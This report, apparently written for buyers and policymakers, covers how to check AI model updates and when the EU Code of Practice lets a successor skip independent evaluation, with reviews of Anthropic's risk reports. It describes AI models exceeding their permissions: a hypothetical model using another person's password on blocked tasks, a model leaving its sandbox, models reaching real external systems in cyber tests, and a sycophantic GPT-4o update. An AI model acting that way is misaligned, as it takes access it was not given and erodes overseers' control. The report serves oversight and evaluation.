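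They also found that an assessor can be too optimistic about a new system even when certain that it is no worse than the old one. This can happen if the assessor starts with the same beliefs about both systems, which seems cautious, and then updates those about the new one with test results. Suppose the old system has a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of failing in 10% of cases. The assessor starts with the same odds for the new system, and after 30 clean tests expects it to fail about 0.4% of the time. But suppose the developer has reduced the 10% to 3% without removing the fault. The new system is better, yet the right estimate after 30 clean tests is 0.9%, because the tests are more likely to miss a rarer fault.

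Salako, Strigini and Zhao, in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extended this work to other claims of improvement, including "proven in use". The 2020 paper by Littlewood and colleagues cites FDA's 510(k) clearance, which tests for "substantial equivalence", as a case where regulators already reason from an old system to a new one. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified their confidence that a replacement was no worse. For bug fixes, they suggest that 50% confidence may be cautious, since programmers are more likely to improve software than to damage it.

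Software can also fail when it stays the same but its surroundings change. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. Ariane 5 flew a different path, the guidance software failed, and the rocket was lost within a minute of its first launch in 1996. A hospital that installs another hospital's AI model unchanged similarly assumes that the model will work as well on its own patients.

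### Checks before switching

A buyer should first find out which version of a model it has and record that version with every result. It should also find out which version other people tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day the model was released. The findings were observations from 23 September, and METR called the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early" in another report. Such a test may still be good evidence about the released model, but the buyer should ask what changed between the snapshot and the release.

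The most useful check is a regression test, which runs the old and new versions on the same cases. The buyer can reuse the cases from its original local validation, provided the developer hasn't seen them, and add every serious failure it has found since. Suppose the old version gets 460 of 500 cases right and the new one gets 445. If each version had received a different 500 cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if the two versions were equally good.

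When both versions handle the same 500 cases, the buyer can look only at the cases where they differ. Suppose the new version gets 20 cases wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, these 25 cases should split roughly evenly. Chance alone would turn 20 or more of them against the new version only about once in 500 times, so the new version is probably less accurate.

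Someone should read those 20 cases even if the new version has the better total, because one missed drug allergy matters more than twenty slightly clumsy summaries. Running the old version twice also helps, because many AI models don't give the same answer every time. If 15 answers change between two runs of the old version, a similar number of changes after the update may mean very little.

Buyers of a system that produces a score have to recheck the alert threshold after an update, as hospitals had to with version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. A new version can rank patients better and still raise twice as many alerts at the old threshold.

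Some tests should cover behaviour that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Staff can remove a file the model needs and see whether it reports that the file is missing. They can tell it that a senior colleague favours a wrong answer and see whether it agrees. A few experienced people should use the new version freely for a day or two. They should have the authority to delay the switch if something seems wrong, even if they can't yet prove it. OpenAI released the update even though its testers had noticed that something seemed wrong.

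If the new version passes, the buyer can run it silently on live cases while staff still see only the old version's output. Wong and colleagues compared the two Epic models in much the same way. Running both versions costs more, because the buyer pays for each, and it may be unnecessary for a tool that drafts newsletters. For a tool that affects patients or benefit claims, it can reveal problems that stored cases missed.

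Refusing every update isn't safe either. A buyer that stayed with Mythos 5 to avoid surprises would have kept the version that went outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios. A buyer that switches should do so well before the old version is retired, while it can still go back. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version.

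## When a new model may skip independent evaluation

After an update, a hospital or law firm can rerun its own cases, but it can't realistically test whether the new model would help someone plan a cyberattack or would evade human control. It depends on the developer, and any outsiders the developer gives access to, for those tests. A European code of practice calls for independent evaluation of the most advanced models before release, but it exempts a new model that the developer judges to be "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

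### When outsiders must test

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfil these duties. A developer can decline to sign the Code and comply another way, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

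The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's lead drafters put the number at about 5 to 15 in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A developer that signs the Code must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of many people, and loss of human control over the model. It runs its own evaluations before release and must normally have qualified independent evaluators run some too. "Independent" means the evaluators don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and reach their own conclusions. The developer must give them adequate access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

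A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for them early and couldn't find any who were qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exemption for similarly safe models matters more for updates, because a developer can use it even when qualified evaluators are available.

None of these evaluations measures whether a model gives a hospital accurate answers, so a buyer would need its own local validation even if every model went through them.

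### What "similarly safe or safer" means

The developer first chooses a "safe reference model". This can be either a model that has completed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office (the EU body that supervises general-purpose models), or any model on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model in detail and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

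A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as the reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it. This gap matters less as models improve, because the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025 and would fail the comparison. But a small, cheap model that millions of people use could still skip independent evaluation this way.

The new model has to meet three conditions for each risk. The developer judges all of them.

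| Condition | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|
| It foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen | A new search for risks, compared with the scenarios for the reference model |
| The new model scores no higher than the reference model | Up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk |
| It knows of no difference that could materially increase the risk | Whatever it knows about both models' abilities, tendencies and safeguards |

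The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and explain to the AI Office how the model meets each condition. It doesn't need the AI Office's agreement before releasing the model. The explanation can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. In that case the developer must send an interim report without delay explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but the report doesn't have to explain how the model qualified for the exemption.

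The benchmark condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a developer retrains a model without changing its abilities, then compares the two versions on ten benchmarks. If chance alone decides which version scores higher on each, the new one will score no higher than the old one on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. The Code therefore allows for a "negligible margin of error" and for minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, but gives no figure for either. A clearly stronger successor shouldn't qualify, whatever its developer's reputation. The exemption mostly suits small updates and cheaper models.

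The Code doesn't directly address whether an exempt model can become the reference for the next one, the way a newly cleared medical device can become a predicate. But it describes exempt models as having parts of the full assessment left to complete, which suggests they can't.

The choice of reference model matters because small increases add up. Suppose each version scores one point higher than the last, and the developer treats increases of up to three points as minor. If it must compare every version with the same fully assessed model, the fourth version no longer qualifies to skip evaluation. If it can compare each version with the one before, the tenth could skip evaluation despite scoring ten points higher than the last model that outsiders tested.

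The exemption also removes some later checks. The developer of an exempt model doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, publish a summary of its safety report or update the report every six months. Outsiders are therefore less likely to find out if the developer's original judgement was wrong.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months seems reasonable if the problem is a technicality, but long if someone has found the reference model to be dangerous. The developer would still have a separate duty to act on any risk it judged unacceptable.

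### A successor with the same scores

Suppose outside evaluators have tested Model A, and its developer then trains Model B to give up less easily on long tasks. Both models can work as agents, carrying out many steps with software tools. When Model A lacks permission for a step, it nearly always stops and reports the problem. In the same situation, Model B sometimes looks for a password in someone else's files and uses it.

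| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning questions | 84% | 84% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 61% | 60% |
| Blocked tasks in which the model uses a password it wasn't given | 1% | 15% |

Model B meets the benchmark condition, which covers only what a model can do. It may also meet the condition about new ways harm could happen, because the developer's scenarios for Model A probably already included unauthorised access. Model B makes that scenario more likely but doesn't create a new one.

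Whether Model B needs outside evaluation then depends on what the developer knows. If the developer has run the blocked-task test, it knows about a difference that could increase the risk of losing control, so outsiders have to evaluate Model B. If it hasn't run the test, it may not know of any such difference, and Model B may be exempt.

A defender of the Code could reply, mostly rightly, that the developer should have found out. The exemption doesn't cover the developer's own evaluations, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and give the model the tools it will have in use. The developer also knows that it trained Model B to be more persistent. A careful developer therefore wouldn't claim the exemption. But outside evaluation is most valuable when the developer's own tests have missed something, as OpenAI's did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and then the developer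 has no known difference to report.

The Code could reduce this problem by adding a short test of agent behaviour to the required benchmarks. At Model B's rate of 15%, a set of 20 blocked tasks would have a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be 18%.

### The argument for an exemption

Independently testing every version would take a lot of evaluators' time. If each of the five major GPT-4o updates had needed 20 business days with outside evaluators, a single team would have spent 100 working days on them, about 40% of a working year. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the Code has a separate exception for developers who can't find any. A team testing a near-copy of an existing model can't examine a much more powerful new one at the same time.

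Delay can also cause harm. If a developer has fixed a dangerous fault, people may be safer switching to the new version right away than using the old one for another month.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement a company's internal work but don't replace it. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them, while outsiders can offer independent methods and specialist knowledge. The teams' knowledge is a good reason to ask the developer how a new version differs from the old one, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide whether anyone else should evaluate it.

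Several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made a broader version of this complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

The AI Office could check some exemption claims by having a random sample of the models evaluated. Suppose developers claim the exemption for ten models in a year. Full outside evaluation of all ten would take 200 working days, while evaluating two at random would take 40. A developer with a doubtful claim would still have an 80% chance of avoiding evaluation, but it would have a reason to first run the tests that might undermine its claim.

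### Signatories and enforcement

By August 2025, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign is still subject to the AI Act.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

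In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The open letter urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The EU can therefore challenge a doubtful exemption, but in late 2026 it was still mainly gathering information.

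### When developers repeat their own assessments

Developers have also set their own rules for when a model needs a new full assessment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for one when a model did notably better in automated tests of risky abilities, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company defined the first condition as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods.

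OpenAI's April 2025 framework applied to any new or updated model with a plausible chance of reaching a risk threshold that the company's existing safeguards reports didn't address. It set no multiple or interval, and its examples included small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in ability.

These rules may be out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's policy, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

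Anthropic's older rule triggered an evaluation after six months of accumulated changes, even if nobody had noticed a difference, so it could catch slow drift. OpenAI's older rule was more flexible, but someone at the company had to expect or notice a gain in ability. Model B is no more capable than Model A, so it might not have triggered an evaluation under OpenAI's rule, or under Anthropic's until six months of changes had accumulated.

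The Code is better on this point. A developer must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's tendencies. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. But the rule again relies on the developer to notice the change, and the developer could still claim the exemption from outside evaluation.

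### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, was low. Part of its argument is that its experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It supports this with evidence about how it trained the newer models and how they behaved in tests. One limitation it lists is that models could change suddenly as they grow.

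Anthropic had made a bolder argument of this kind before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company meant its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to future models too, within a specified scope. Outsiders can at least examine this argument, unlike a buyer's general trust in the company's name.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the newer report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher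 risk.

The reason for a favourable verdict affects how well the verdict applies to the next model. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a successor with equally limited abilities is probably safe too, and benchmark scores are good evidence of those limits. Equal scores are much weaker evidence of safety if the first model is safe because it behaves well. METR's agreement was based mostly on limited abilities, so it offers little reassurance about a more capable model.

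Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report couldn't have discovered this.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who looked only at the overall verdicts would conclude that METR had simply confirmed Anthropic's position twice.

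METR's access, and Anthropic's power over what it published, varied a good deal between these reviews and an earlier evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus 10 business days of access for a few tests | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
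| Automated research, November | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR (2026) describes the unpaid Mythos 5.1 evaluation as preliminary. The evaluators had 10 days of access, half of what the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member.

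Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The company deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear. But a veto makes published reviews less informative as a group, because readers can't know whether a developer has blocked others. The Code is stricter with developers when outside evaluators test a model after its release. A developer normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. This arrangement doesn't cover exempt models.

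Preparing for a review can also reveal problems. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

The following month, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Anthropic found the missed transcripts before METR had analysed them, but METR's request had made the company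 look again.

### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

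The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. Each would also announce a plan by then for technical controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

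Little is known about how the audits will work. The companies will hire the auditors and presumably pay them, which could create the same conflict of interest as when cloud companies pay their own security assessors. The announced commitments don't specify which models or internal records the auditors can see, whether they can publish their findings, or whether they must report to the government. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

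How useful the audits are to a buyer will depend on these details. An auditor who sees only a company's written policies can check whether the policies exist, but not whether a new model follows instructions. An auditor who can test every major version might catch a change like Model B's. The word "monitor" suggests continuing work rather than a single inspection, but the commitments don't include a rule for when a new model needs a new audit.

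Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January. An auditor hired on 31 December would have only about 20 working days before the review, so the committee may have to rely mostly on the company's own account.
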